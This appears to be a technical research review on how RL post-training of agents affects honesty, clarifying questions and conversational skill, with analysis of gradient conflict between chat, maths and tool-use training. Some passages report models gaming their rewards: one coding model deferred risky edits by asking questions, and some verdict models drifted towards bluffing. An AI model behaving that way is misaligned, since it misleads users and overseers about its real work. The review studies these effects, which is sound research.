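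That gives honesty only limited protection, because nothing maintains the behaviour either. Sullivan and Koller prove a related result in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026). If a reward checks only the final answer, the wording of a model's reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. Supervised fine-tuning sets a finite limit on that drift. The theorem covers reasoning, not messages to users, and shows that drift can happen, not that it will. Cursor did see its model start leaving long chains of thought in code comments during RL. It rewards coding style and communication, and adds more rewards when such habits appear.

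The pushes on a report stop cancelling once developers charge for length. Cursor subtracts a penalty of the form

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ is a weighted total of effort that includes turns, tool calls and the tokens of the final message, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. An extra unit of effort costs $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, chosen here for illustration, that is 0.5 when the model has spent 3 units and 0.1 when it has spent 99.

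Cursor's reason is that people notice extra effort more on easy tasks. But the same curve penalizes a question or a paragraph of explanation most on short jobs like the bookkeeper's. Cursor's communication rewards may make up for this. A developer who adopted the penalty without those rewards would train the model to say less to the user.

Even a tiny penalty can matter if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight repairs pass, and four of them end with an explanation that lowers the reward by 0.01. The rewards are then 0.99 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the explained repairs get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. This makes $g$ −2, about twice the disadvantage of asking in the export example. Cursor leaves out the division to avoid magnifying small differences in behaviour among equally correct attempts.

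### How well the equation predicts

Reflection AI tested a related equation for the reward itself, $dR/dt = \kappa\eta\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards within a group. Under this equation, reward should rise as long as some attempts do better than others. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, which explains about 62% of the variation. The pass@k ceiling, the best score that the starting model reaches in $k$ attempts, correlated at only 0.46, which explains about 21%. The equation's result is impressive because it has only one constant, which was fitted on a single run.

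There is less evidence for the equation for behaviours. Reflection AI measured $\pi$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups of rollouts before RL began, and correctly predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. It used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes against template-heavy answers and needless markdown. But the correlation of 0.79 is for rewards, not behaviours. Automated graders counted the misbehaviours, so any errors they made affect the results. All of this evidence comes from one laboratory, and from the expert it trained for conversation and safety, not its coding expert. None of the forecasts it describes is about attentiveness to the user.

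Measuring $g$ by comparing rollouts can also mislead. In most rollouts that include a report of a missing file, a file really was missing, and those rollouts will fail more often. Honest reports would then seem to lower the score, even though the missing file caused the failures.

In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov independently derive the same form from the gradients of a GRPO step. They find that the update to a verdict's log-odds scales with $h(1-h)$ times the difference in expected reward, where $h$ is the probability of that verdict. Their models judged whether programs were correct. The models always received a reward for answering "correct", but received one for "buggy" only if they also gave an input that made the program fail.

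Bottman and Oblomkov also found that training on some items changes how models answer others. Rewarding the answer "correct" on correct programs made the models more likely to give it for buggy programs too. In runs whose payoffs only slightly favoured honesty, the models first moved towards bluffing, almost completely so on code, and then recovered. In one run with only buggy programs, honesty rose from the start. Similarly, training on thousands of complete requests, where asking is pointless, could teach a model not to ask about the few incomplete ones. No one has shown this for clarifying questions, but it would explain how training on well-specified tasks could harm a model's behaviour elsewhere.

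*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about prediction. It took quirks that the open model Tülu 3 had picked up in supervised fine-tuning and tracked them through preference training and RL. Some grew and others shrank, and no simple scheme predicted which. The paper suggests looking at which features the preference data favoured, which is close to measuring $g$. The two results are compatible if forecasts require knowing the reward gap as well as the behaviour.

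### Counts before and after training

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted a model's questions, explanations or progress reports before and after agentic RL with an outcome-only reward and no user present. The closest record is in *LEGO-RL* (2026), which scanned 420 coding sessions from the start of a training run and 420 from the end. By the end, agents reread a file they had edited in 98.1% of sessions, up from 73.6%, and ran the test suite in 93.6%, up from 85.0%. They also looked at an average of 6.9 files before their first edit, up from 3.5. *LEGO-RL* does not list questions or explanations among the habits it counted.

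Those changes suggest a harmless reason why the agent might ask fewer questions. An agent that reads twice as many files finds more of the answers itself, which a user would prefer. The decline would be a problem only if the agent also stopped asking about things that aren't in the files.

Math problems are a cleaner test of guessing, though they involve no tools or user. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Shi, Zhao and Song trained four models on competition problems and told them to answer "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0, the same rewards as in the export example. After RL, each model refused at most 2% of the problems that the researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. *Omni-Persona* (2026) found a similar shift in multimodal models, which answered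 more often after RL but got no better at judging when to abstain.

Shi and colleagues largely reversed the effect by making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarding refusals on those. Three of the models then refused between 73% and 90% of the unanswerable test problems. Their accuracy on solvable problems mostly held steady or fell by a few points, though it fell by up to ten points on one set of only 40 problems. The fourth model, a small one specialised in mathematics, still refused just 1%, which the selection equation would predict if the model hardly ever refused to begin with. The improvement in the other three suggests that the original reward had suppressed refusals without destroying the ability to refuse.

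Training reduces a model's questions much less when someone answers them. Rajput and Vogelstein, in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), trained a small coding model on problems with damaged descriptions and rewarded it for the share of tests passed. A simulated user answered the model's questions, and a budget limited the average number it asked per problem. Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per problem and passed 69% of tests. With a budget of 1.0, which seldom constrained it, two runs ended at 0.86 and 1.07 questions, with 78% and 76% of tests passed, respectively. A budget of 0.5 cut questions to about 0.45 without a significant change in tests passed.

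So a reward based only on tests doesn't have to discourage the model from asking questions, since the answers can help it pass. However, the experiment may understate the effect of RL. The updates excluded the tokens with which the model chose between asking and answering, so RL could change that choice only indirectly, through the shared weights.

A reward can even encourage too many questions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Cursor's coding model on its interactions with real users. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Someone who only counted questions would have mistaken this for progress, but the share of responses with edits fell until the developers changed the reward.

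Responsiveness also involves more than the number of questions a model asks. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to find the functions that needed changing to meet a vague request. The model could ask a simulated user questions, but it was rewarded only for succeeding at the task. Its task score rose from 38.6 to 56.8, while the share of sessions that made little work for the user hardly changed (43.7% to 42.5%). But the share of sessions in which it followed the user's preferences about how to interact fell from 69.1% to 57.4%, and on a web research task it fell from 64.8% to 48.2%. These figures cover only sessions in which the model asked something, so part of the fall may reflect a change in which sessions those were.

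In another run without a reward for following preferences, compliance with a request to use the JSON format fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. If compliance had no effect on task success, training should have left it unchanged. Perhaps the format interfered with the task, or perhaps training other behaviours changed the same weights and reduced compliance as a side effect. An equation that models one behaviour at a time can't capture the second possibility.

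Training can also weaken a model's use of the answers it gets. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), Zou, Chen and colleagues had a model question a simulated patient and rewarded only the final result. The reward rose during training, but the model drew out no more new facts per turn than before. When the researchers replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown", the score of the untrained model fell by about a quarter, from 41.25 to 30.50, while that of the trained model fell by only 9%, from 61.00 to 55.50.

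The trained model was better at the task and depended less on what the patient told it. Zou and colleagues trace this to a circular problem. A model that makes poor use of answers scores about the same whether its questions are good or useless, so the reward does little to teach it to ask good ones. It then gets little information that could help it learn to use answers better. The bookkeeper's agent could similarly ask about the date format and then carry on with its first guess.

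## Gradient conflict between chat and other training domains

Training for tool use could harm conversation through gradient conflict, even if the reward doesn't discourage good conversation. Researchers have measured such conflict between chat and mathematics, but apparently not between chat and tool use.

### What one step does to another skill

Let $L_{\text{chat}}$ and $L_{\text{agent}}$ be a model's losses on conversation and on agentic tasks, where lower is better. The gradient of a loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights the opposite way. One step of size $\eta$ on agentic data alone changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{agent}}$. For a small step, the chat loss becomes

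$$L_{\text{chat}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{agent}}) \approx L_{\text{chat}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{chat}} \cdot g_{\text{agent}}.$$

The inner product on the right multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the agentic step also lowers the chat loss. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the chat loss rises. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal, and any effect on chat comes from terms in $\eta^2$ and higher, which the approximation leaves out. Researchers usually report the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths and runs from −1 to 1.

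The "chat" and "agent" gradients are averages over many prompts, and prompts within each domain can conflict with one another. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) apply the same expansion to pairs of prompts in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. They show that giving extra weight to prompts a model rarely solves can lower its average success rate if those prompts conflict with the rest. The effect of agentic training on chat could therefore depend on which tasks developers emphasize, as well as how many they include.

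### Projecting the conflict away

In 2020, Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called PCGrad, or gradient surgery. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, give the rule as

$$g_i^{\text{proj}} = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j \quad \text{if } g_i \cdot g_j < 0,$$

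and likewise with $i$ and $j$ swapped. The update then uses the sum of the two projected gradients.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and that chat improves fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$ and agentic skill in the direction $(-2, 1)$. The two directions conflict because their inner product is −2. An update along their sum, $(-1, 1)$, makes chat worse because its inner product with the chat direction is −1. The same update improves agentic skill by 3, in units of the step size.

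PCGrad turns the agent's direction into $(-2, 1) + 2\,(1, 0) = (0, 1)$ and the chat direction into $(1, 0) + 0.4\,(-2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)$. Their sum is $(0.2, 1.4)$, which improves chat by 0.2 and agentic skill by 1. Both skills now improve, but agentic skill improves only a third as fast as before, even though the new update happens to be as long as the old one.

The lengths of the gradients matter too. If the agent's direction shrinks to a fifth of its length, $(-0.4, 0.2)$, the angle stays the same, but the plain sum becomes $(0.6, 0.2)$, which now improves chat and makes agentic skill worse. *ASTOR* (2026), which trains one model on four kinds of coding task, cites earlier evidence that this imbalance is common in multi-task RL. Tasks with larger gradients dominate training, whether or not the model learns more from them.

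### Maths before chat, and chat before maths

Cai and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments on conversation. They trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with RL on maths problems and on real users' chat prompts. A maths answer earned a reward if it matched the reference answer, and a separate reward model scored the chat replies. Some later runs added instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.

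These experiments use maths as a proxy for agentic work. As in agentic training, a checker scores the outcome, but the models used no tools and did no long tasks.

The maths score below is the average accuracy on three benchmarks. The chat score averages a win rate against GPT-4 (AlpacaEval 2), a creative writing grade, and a WildBench score. It can be negative because WildBench compares replies with GPT-4's on a scale from −100 to 100. Training ran for two epochs, or passes through the data, on each domain.

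| Training | Qwen maths | Qwen chat | Llama maths | Llama chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 | not given | not given |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Equal mix | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mix, global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Mix, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

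Both models got worse at chat when maths training followed chat training. Qwen lost about 7 points, and Llama lost all 29. Most of Llama's loss came from WildBench, where its score fell from 35.6 to −35.0. When chat training came second, Qwen's maths score ended only 1.3 points below that of the maths-only model.

Training on maths first also limited how much Qwen learned from its later chat training, leaving it 9.6 points below the chat-only model on chat. This is negative transfer in the strict sense, since the chat-only model had the same chat training without the maths. Training on chat first lowered the maths score much less, by 1.3 points according to the paper's text or 0.9 according to its detailed scores. But Llama scored slightly higher on chat after starting with maths than with chat training alone, so the 9.6-point loss may be specific to Qwen.

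Cai and colleagues explain the asymmetry through entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy usually fell during maths training and rose during chat training. A model that starts chat training with low entropy writes similar replies on each attempt at a prompt, and GRPO can learn only from differences between attempts. A model that starts maths training after chat training produces more varied attempts. The explanation fits Qwen's entropy curves, but this correlation can't show that low entropy caused the poor chat scores.

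The length of each stage also mattered. With four epochs of chat followed by two of maths, Qwen scored 61.6 on maths and 47.2 on chat, close to the best single-domain scores. Two further epochs of maths lowered the chat score to 40.3 without improving the maths score.

Some of the interference may affect the format of answers more than the underlying skill. In early runs, Cai and colleagues rewarded correct maths answers without requiring a strict layout that separated the thinking from the response, and maths scores dropped drastically during the chat stage. Scores held up when the reward required the layout. Even in the main experiments, though, when instruction-following training came third, after maths and then chat, Qwen's maths score fell to 0.9. A score that low looks more like a formatting failure than a loss of maths skill.

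### Mixing the domains, with and without surgery

Cai and colleagues also mixed maths and chat within each batch. With an equal mix, Qwen scored 2.4 points below the maths-only model on maths and 9.9 points below the chat-only model on chat. Raising the share of maths steadily improved the maths score, but even a mix with 90% maths didn't reach the maths-only score. Chat scores followed the proportions less regularly. During mixed training, the maths and chat gradients often conflicted, and one was often much larger than the other.

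They then applied PCGrad to each module of the network separately. These models are transformers, whose modules include attention blocks, which pass information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token on its own. Maths and chat may conflict in one module and agree in another. Projecting the whole gradient at once can therefore interfere with updates that did not conflict, or miss a conflict in one module because agreement elsewhere cancels it out. Modular surgery projects only in modules where the maths and chat gradients have a negative inner product. The projections took about 163 seconds in a 30-hour run.

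Compared with the equal mix, modular surgery raised the average over all benchmarks by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. On both models, the chat score was higher than after chat-only training. These results are consistent with gradient conflict causing the loss of chat skill and modular surgery repairing it.

However, the details weaken the case for the modular version. Ordinary PCGrad, applied to the whole gradient, came within 0.7 points of the modular version's average on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama. Qwen's chat gain also depends heavily on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the equal mix scored 26.2, chat-only training 57.2 and the modular version 59.3. WildBench, which includes conversations with several turns, is the benchmark closest to conversation, and it showed no harm from mixing in maths. The equal mix scored 47.1 there, compared with 44.7 for chat-only training.

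Adding a third domain, instruction-following, reduced surgery's advantage on Qwen to 0.4 points. Plain mixing now scored 49.3 on chat, up from 38.0 with two domains, while modular surgery scored 48.2. The extra data helped chat nearly as much as surgery had in the two-domain experiment. On Llama, surgery still led by 5.3 points. Gradient surgery can help, but these results don't suggest that a model needs it to be good at both chat and maths.

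### Why RL may interfere less than imitation

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about RL. They trained small reasoning models on maths, science, logic and code, one after another. With SFT, accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31% to 9%, even though logic was one of the four, while with RL it rose to 43%. When they trained on a single subject, SFT lowered accuracy on the others by an average of 5.1 points, whereas RL raised it by 2.3.

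Their explanation starts from the fact that GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. Let $S_k$ be the direction that makes attempt $k$ more likely, and let $\bar S$ be the average of these directions over the $G$ attempts at a prompt. Since the advantages $A_k$ sum to zero, subtracting $\bar S$ from every $S_k$ changes nothing:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k \,(S_k - \bar S).$$

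Features shared by all the attempts therefore cancel out of the gradient. For example, if all eight attempts at the export task use the same programming language, the update doesn't need to make that language more likely. In SFT, by contrast, the update pushes the model towards everything in each demonstration.

This puts a limit on how large the inner product between two tasks can be. Let $V_i$ be the typical size of $S_k - \bar S$ on task $i$, and let $M_i$ be the typical size of the gradient from a demonstration. In GRPO the squared advantages average 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product by the lengths of its vectors, gives

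$$|g_i \cdot g_j| \le V_i V_j \;\text{ for RL}, \qquad |g_i \cdot g_j| \le M_i M_j \;\text{ for SFT}.$$

Zhu and colleagues measured sizes of about 0.01 for $V$ and 7.1 for $M$. The limit is therefore about 0.0001 for RL and 50 for SFT.

That gap exaggerates the difference in harm. The small $V_i$ that limits the harm from an RL step also limits how much the step improves its own task, since to first order the improvement is $\eta \lVert g_i \rVert^2$, which is at most $\eta V_i^2$. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradients, so a small gradient needn't produce a small change in the weights. A fair comparison would measure how much chat skill a model loses for each unit of agentic skill it gains.

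The bounds also leave out the sign of the inner product. In a further argument, Zhu and colleagues assume that all tasks share one dominant direction. SFT keeps that direction, so its gradients for different tasks are nearly parallel, which they count as interference. But to first order, a step that lowers the loss on one task also lowers it on another if their gradients are parallel, so the shared direction alone can't explain why SFT did so much damage.

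The total size of the weight changes is a better explanation. SFT moved the weights by about 7.4 in total and RL by only about 0.03. The changes from different RL tasks were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of around 0.00001, compared with about 0.1 or more for SFT. Some SFT changes, such as those for maths and code, pointed in opposite directions.

*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also reports that RL reduces conflict between tasks. It attributes this to three features of RL: the model trains on its own text, it learns from bad attempts as well as good ones, and the algorithm itself reduces conflict. If these results carry over to agents, training on demonstrations of tool use would be more likely to harm conversation than RL on tool use, though developers often use both.

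The findings of Zhu and colleagues are compatible with those of Cai and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues compared RL with SFT, while Cai and colleagues compared RL on two domains with RL on one. RL can cause much less interference than SFT and still cause some. Zhu and colleagues also found an exception to their own result. When they combined a model trained on games such as Sudoku with their maths model, accuracy fell by 4% on maths and 6% on the games.

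The two studies disagree about how often RL gradients conflict, and their choice of domains may explain why. Maths, science, logic and code all have answers that a program can check. Chat was the only domain in either study whose reward came from a learned model of human preferences, and such a reward can favour a different style or length in every reply. Cai and colleagues also started with base models, which still had to learn how to answer, while Zhu and colleagues started with models that could already reason at length. No one has varied these conditions one at a time.

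### Harm without opposed gradients

Training on one domain can reduce a model's skill in another even when the two domains' gradients are nearly orthogonal. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score reached 66.5 after the maths stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after writing. When they instead trained on all four domains together, the cosine between the full gradients for maths and question answering stayed near zero throughout.

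The first of two possible reasons they found is that averaging over the whole network hid local differences. Some modules showed consistent conflict between maths and question answering and others consistent agreement, as Cai and colleagues had found for maths and chat.

Second, the first-order rule looks at one small step, while a training stage moves the weights a long way. If later training moves the weights by $\delta$ in total, the change in an earlier skill's loss is exactly

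$$\Delta L = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} \bar H\, \delta,$$

where $g$ is the earlier skill's gradient before the move and $\bar H$ is a weighted average of its curvature along the way. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. At the end of a training stage, $g$ is usually close to zero because the model has largely stopped improving. The first term is then small whichever way the weights move, and most of the damage comes from the second.

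Suppose chat training has brought one weight to its best value, and moving it by $d$ in either direction raises the chat loss by $50d^2$. Moving the weight by 0.01 then raises the loss by only 0.005, but moving it by 0.1 raises it by 0.5. The first-order rule predicts no harm in either case, because the gradient at the best value is zero. So the total size of the weight changes matters, and an agentic stage could harm chat even if its gradients were orthogonal to chat's at the start.

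Ding and colleagues tested the idea by undoing part of the question-answering update. They chose parts of the network that both domains use, that question answering had changed a lot, and that the two domains had changed in different directions. Restoring 9.8% of the units recovered 57% of the lost maths accuracy and hardly affected question answering. Directly after the maths stage, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply along the selected changes as along random ones. At two later checkpoints the curvature was negative, so it can't simply be a fixed property of those weights.

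A short extra round of maths training brought the maths score back up from 57.7 to 66.0, while the other three scores changed by less than 0.6 points. If agentic training has hurt conversation, a developer might be able to repair it with a brief return to conversation data, without repeating the whole training process.

Training on other domains did very little harm to creative writing, the domain closest to chat in this study. The model scored 86.2 with writing training alone, 86.5 when three stages of other training came first, and 87.0 with joint training on all four domains. Training on code, maths or question answering alone left writing within about a point of the starting model's 82.4. By contrast, chat fell by 9.6 points in Cai and colleagues' experiment. The starting model may again explain the difference, since this one had already been through extensive post-training. Each score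 comes from a single run, so the small gains could be noise. But the absence of a large loss is informative, because a released agent usually starts from a model that can already write.

### Would better weights do as well?

A developer can also deal with a conflict by giving chat more weight in the total loss. In the two-weight example, fixed loss weights of 2.2 on chat and 1 on agentic tasks give the update $(0.2, 1)$, which improves both skills. PCGrad's update $(0.2, 1.4)$ equals $3 \times (1, 0) + 1.4 \times (-2, 1)$, so with two tasks PCGrad is also a weighted sum of the gradients, but its weights change from step to step.

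Research on multi-task learning that predates current agents suggests that simple weighting is hard to beat. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses, together with standard techniques for stabilizing training, matched or beat complicated multi-task methods in both supervised learning and RL. They suggest that many of these methods helped partly by discouraging overfitting. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights did as well as specialized methods on a range of language and vision tasks, and that earlier studies had compared new methods with poorly tuned baselines.

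Finding good weights is the hard part. The search in that paper took too much computing for routine use. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) also got competitive results from fixed weights, but only by taking those weights from runs of the specialized methods. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that, in theory, no weighted sum can reach some good compromises between tasks, although this has seldom mattered in large experiments. It proposes a way to find good weights within a single training run.

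Most of this evidence comes from smaller models and different kinds of task. Ding and colleagues report a more recent comparison using RL on a language model. Plain joint training averaged 65.6 over the four domains, and CGPO, which adjusts the update for each domain, averaged 65.3. The difference is too small to favour either method, and there is no sign that CGPO was necessary.

The objection applies to Cai and colleagues' main gains, which are measured against an equal mix of chat and maths. They also tried a few other mixing ratios, but that is not a proper search over loss weights. Unlike fixed weights, modular surgery in effect chooses different weights for each module. Whether this matters depends on how it compares with a well-tuned weighted sum, but the small gap between modular and ordinary surgery suggests any advantage would be modest.

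If tuned weights are enough, chat and agentic skill may still compete, but agentic training wouldn't have to cause a large loss of conversational skill.

Gradient conflict can also appear in a model that developers have trained well. Suppose that training has reached the best compromise for a given pair of weights. No step can improve the weighted total any further, so

$$w_{\text{chat}}\, g_{\text{chat}} + w_{\text{agent}}\, g_{\text{agent}} = 0.$$

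When a model settles on a compromise between chat and agentic training, the two gradients cancel, so unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, then removes both entirely, and the model stops changing. A negative cosine between the gradients late in training can therefore mean that the model has reached such a compromise. It doesn't show that the model converses worse than it would have without the agentic data.

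### The missing measurement for tool use

Nobody seems to have directly measured the inner product between a conversation gradient and a tool-use gradient and published the result. The closest work compares other gradients. Li, Yi and colleagues found that the gradients for an agent's reasoning and its tool calls were nearly orthogonal within the agent's rollouts. *CGL* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces and uses gradient surgery to remove conflict between imitation and RL on the same kind of work.

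Results from maths training could overstate or understate the conflict between tool use and chat. Tool calls follow a rigid format that ordinary replies don't share, so the two might depend on largely separate parts of the network and interfere less than maths and chat do. But an agent deciding whether to ask the bookkeeper or edit the file draws on both skills. If conversation data reward asking and agentic tasks reward carrying on, the gradients could conflict on these decisions, where responsiveness matters most. An average over all chat prompts might barely show this conflict.

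*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports the closest experiment with tools. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14 million examples, about 30% of them chat, and then ran RL separately on five domains. The agentic run used tasks for a workplace assistant. It raised the score on BFCL v3, a test of tool use, from 50.1 to 59.1. Instruction-following also rose slightly, from 79.5 to 81.3 on one benchmark and from 38.4 to 40.8 on another.

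RL on all five domains together did better still, with 60.7 on tool use and 93.5 and 61.2 on the two instruction-following benchmarks. RL on instruction-following alone had reached 90.9 and 59.5, so adding tool use and the other domains didn't prevent the model from learning to follow instructions. The paper concludes that gradient interference is small, but it infers this from benchmark scores and doesn't report gradient measurements.

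These results are evidence against the broad claim that agentic RL makes models bad at following instructions. They are much weaker evidence about conversation, because the instruction-following benchmarks check explicit constraints, such as leaving out commas. A model could satisfy all of these constraints and still never ask a necessary clarifying question, such as which date format a bookkeeper's accountant needs.

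## Acting and speaking inside one agent

Li and colleagues measured the gradients of an agent's reasoning and tool calls as part of a wider study of interference within a single agent. They separated the agent's tool-call tokens from all its other tokens, then tested whether training on one kind interferes with the other.

They call the other tokens "reasoning", which is a little misleading because their formal definition counts every token the model writes as either tool use or reasoning. In the export session, the command that runs the tests is tool use, and the closing message to the bookkeeper is reasoning. An appendix describes reasoning more narrowly, as the model's thinking blocks. Under the formal definition, the study compares tool use with everything else the model writes, including what it says to the user.

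That makes it a near proxy for this report's question, but the agents had very little to say. They answered factual questions using a Wikipedia search tool and could take at most four actions. They were told to give only the answer, and received a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They had no user to consult, so the results measure how often they were right, not how well they spoke.

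### Six variants of one model

To train only some of the tokens, Li and colleagues multiplied each token's term in the RL update by a mask $m_t$:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[A(\tau)\sum_t m_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t})\right].$$

Setting $m_t$ to 1 for tool-call tokens and 0 for all others trains the model only on its tool calls. The model still writes the whole rollout, and the reward depends on all of it, but the update excludes the masked tokens.

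Li and colleagues ran three training runs with different masks, which gave them four variants including the starting model. They made two more by alternating between two models within one rollout.

| Variant | Model that writes the tool calls | Model that writes everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Base | starting model | starting model |
| Tool-only | trained on calls | the same trained model |
| Reasoning-only | trained on other text | the same trained model |
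| Joint | trained on both | the same trained model |
| Tool hybrid | trained on calls | starting model |
| Reasoning hybrid | starting model | trained on other text |

The hybrids are useful because masking a skill out of training doesn't protect it. Training on tool calls changes weights that the model also uses for its other text. In the tool hybrid, the starting model writes that other text, so this training can't affect it directly.

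Each variant answered each question 50 times. The share of correct answers $s$ gives the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and a method called Capability Effect Attribution splits $z$ into a sum of effects. There is one effect for the starting model, one for each trained skill, and one for each pair of capabilities that share weights. Six variants give six equations in six unknowns. For the pair that matters here, tool use and reasoning, the solution is

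$$\lambda = z_{\text{joint}} - z_{\text{tool}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} + z_{\text{base}}.$$

The hybrids do not appear in this formula. The coefficient $\lambda$ compares the gain from joint training with the sum of the gains from training each skill alone. Li and colleagues interpret a negative value as interference and a positive one as synergy.

The paper reports negative values for most questions in two datasets, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its revised version reports the same pattern on two more datasets and with a Llama model. Accuracy was higher on the questions with negative values than on those with positive values.

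### Diminishing returns look the same

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, either kind of training alone raises that to 60%, and joint training raises it to 75%. Joint training is clearly the best choice. But the coefficient is

$$\lambda = 1.10 - 0.41 - 0.41 - 1.39 \approx -1.1.$$

The formula adds the gains in log-odds. Each kind of training alone multiplies the odds of a correct answer by six, from 0.25 to 1.5, so the two together should multiply them by 36, to 9, which is an accuracy of 90%. Any lower accuracy counts as interference.

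The coefficient is negative even when the two skills work entirely independently. Suppose each kind of training fixes half of the failures, whatever the other does. The failure rate then falls from 80% to 40% with one and to 20% with both. Neither skill has got in the other's way, yet $\lambda$ is about −0.8. More generally, let $f$ be the starting failure rate and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of failures that remain after each kind of training. If the two work independently, then

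$$e^{\lambda} = \frac{(1-f)(1-abf)}{(1-af)(1-bf)}.$$

The numerator is smaller than the denominator by exactly $f(1-a)(1-b)$, so $\lambda$ is negative whenever both kinds of training help.

Such overlap is plausible in a search agent. Writing better queries can turn up a passage that states the answer plainly, while reading more skillfully can let the model find the answer in a mediocre passage. A model that has learned one of these skills therefore has less to gain from the other.

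Diminishing returns would also explain why the negative values occur where accuracy is high. If each kind of training alone raises accuracy from 20% to 90%, the formula predicts 99.7% from joint training. With only 50 answers, 99.7% can't be distinguished from 100%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the calculation needs a cap. If a perfect score is counted as 49.5 correct answers out of 50, a model that earns one would still get a coefficient of −1.2.

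The coefficient therefore can't establish negative transfer. A better test would compare the tool-only model with the tool hybrid. Both were trained on calls alone, but only in the tool-only model can that training affect the rest of the text. If the tool-only model scored lower, that would show that training on calls had damaged what the agent writes outside them. This contrast is one of the six effects in the method, but Li and colleagues base their argument on $\lambda$.

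Their tables also allow a rough test of the opposite question, whether adding tool training to reasoning training helps or hurts. On Natural Questions, a set of single-step factual questions, the reasoning hybrid scored 0.435 with the 3B model, and a jointly trained model scored 0.397. With the 7B model, the two were nearly equal (0.438 and 0.429). On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the hybrid and joint scores were close with the 3B model (0.324 and 0.331), but joint training was well ahead with the 7B model (0.327 and 0.386). This evidence is mixed at best. The joint scores also come from a separate paper, by Jin and colleagues, and the comparison assumes that the hybrids started from the same Instruct models.

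### Orthogonal gradients

Li and colleagues use gradients to explain the interference they infer. For each question, they sampled 16 rollouts and computed separate gradients for the tool-call tokens and the other tokens, without updating the model. Across rollouts, gradients for the same kind of token pointed in similar directions, while gradients for different kinds were nearly orthogonal. The first version of the paper called this "gradient conflict", but an appendix to the revised version uses the more accurate term "misalignment".

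Orthogonal gradients don't conflict, because to first order a small step along one leaves the other skill unchanged. Suppose tool use improves fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$ and reasoning in the direction $(0, 1)$. Their sum, $(1, 1)$, lies at 45 degrees to both but still improves each by 1, as much as a separate step would. This contradicts Li and colleagues' argument that adding the two gradients forces the update into a compromise that suits neither skill.

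If the optimizer limits the length of each step, both skills improve more slowly. Shortening the update to length 1 reduces each skill's improvement to 0.71. The slowdown matters if training stops early, but neither skill gets worse.

Unrelated directions would also be nearly orthogonal, since two directions chosen at random in a space with billions of dimensions almost always are. The measurement suggests that training on calls and training on other text push the weights in largely unrelated directions. The angles aren't evidence of harm, though harm could still come from local conflicts that cancel out in the full gradient, or from curvature over a long run, as in the work of Ding and colleagues.

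### Separate adapters for calls and text

The best evidence for competition comes from the remedy, because that comparison doesn't depend on the coefficient or the angles. Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART) freezes the original network and trains two small add-ons called adapters, one for tool-call tokens and one for all others. A layer with frozen weights $W$ turns its input $h$ into

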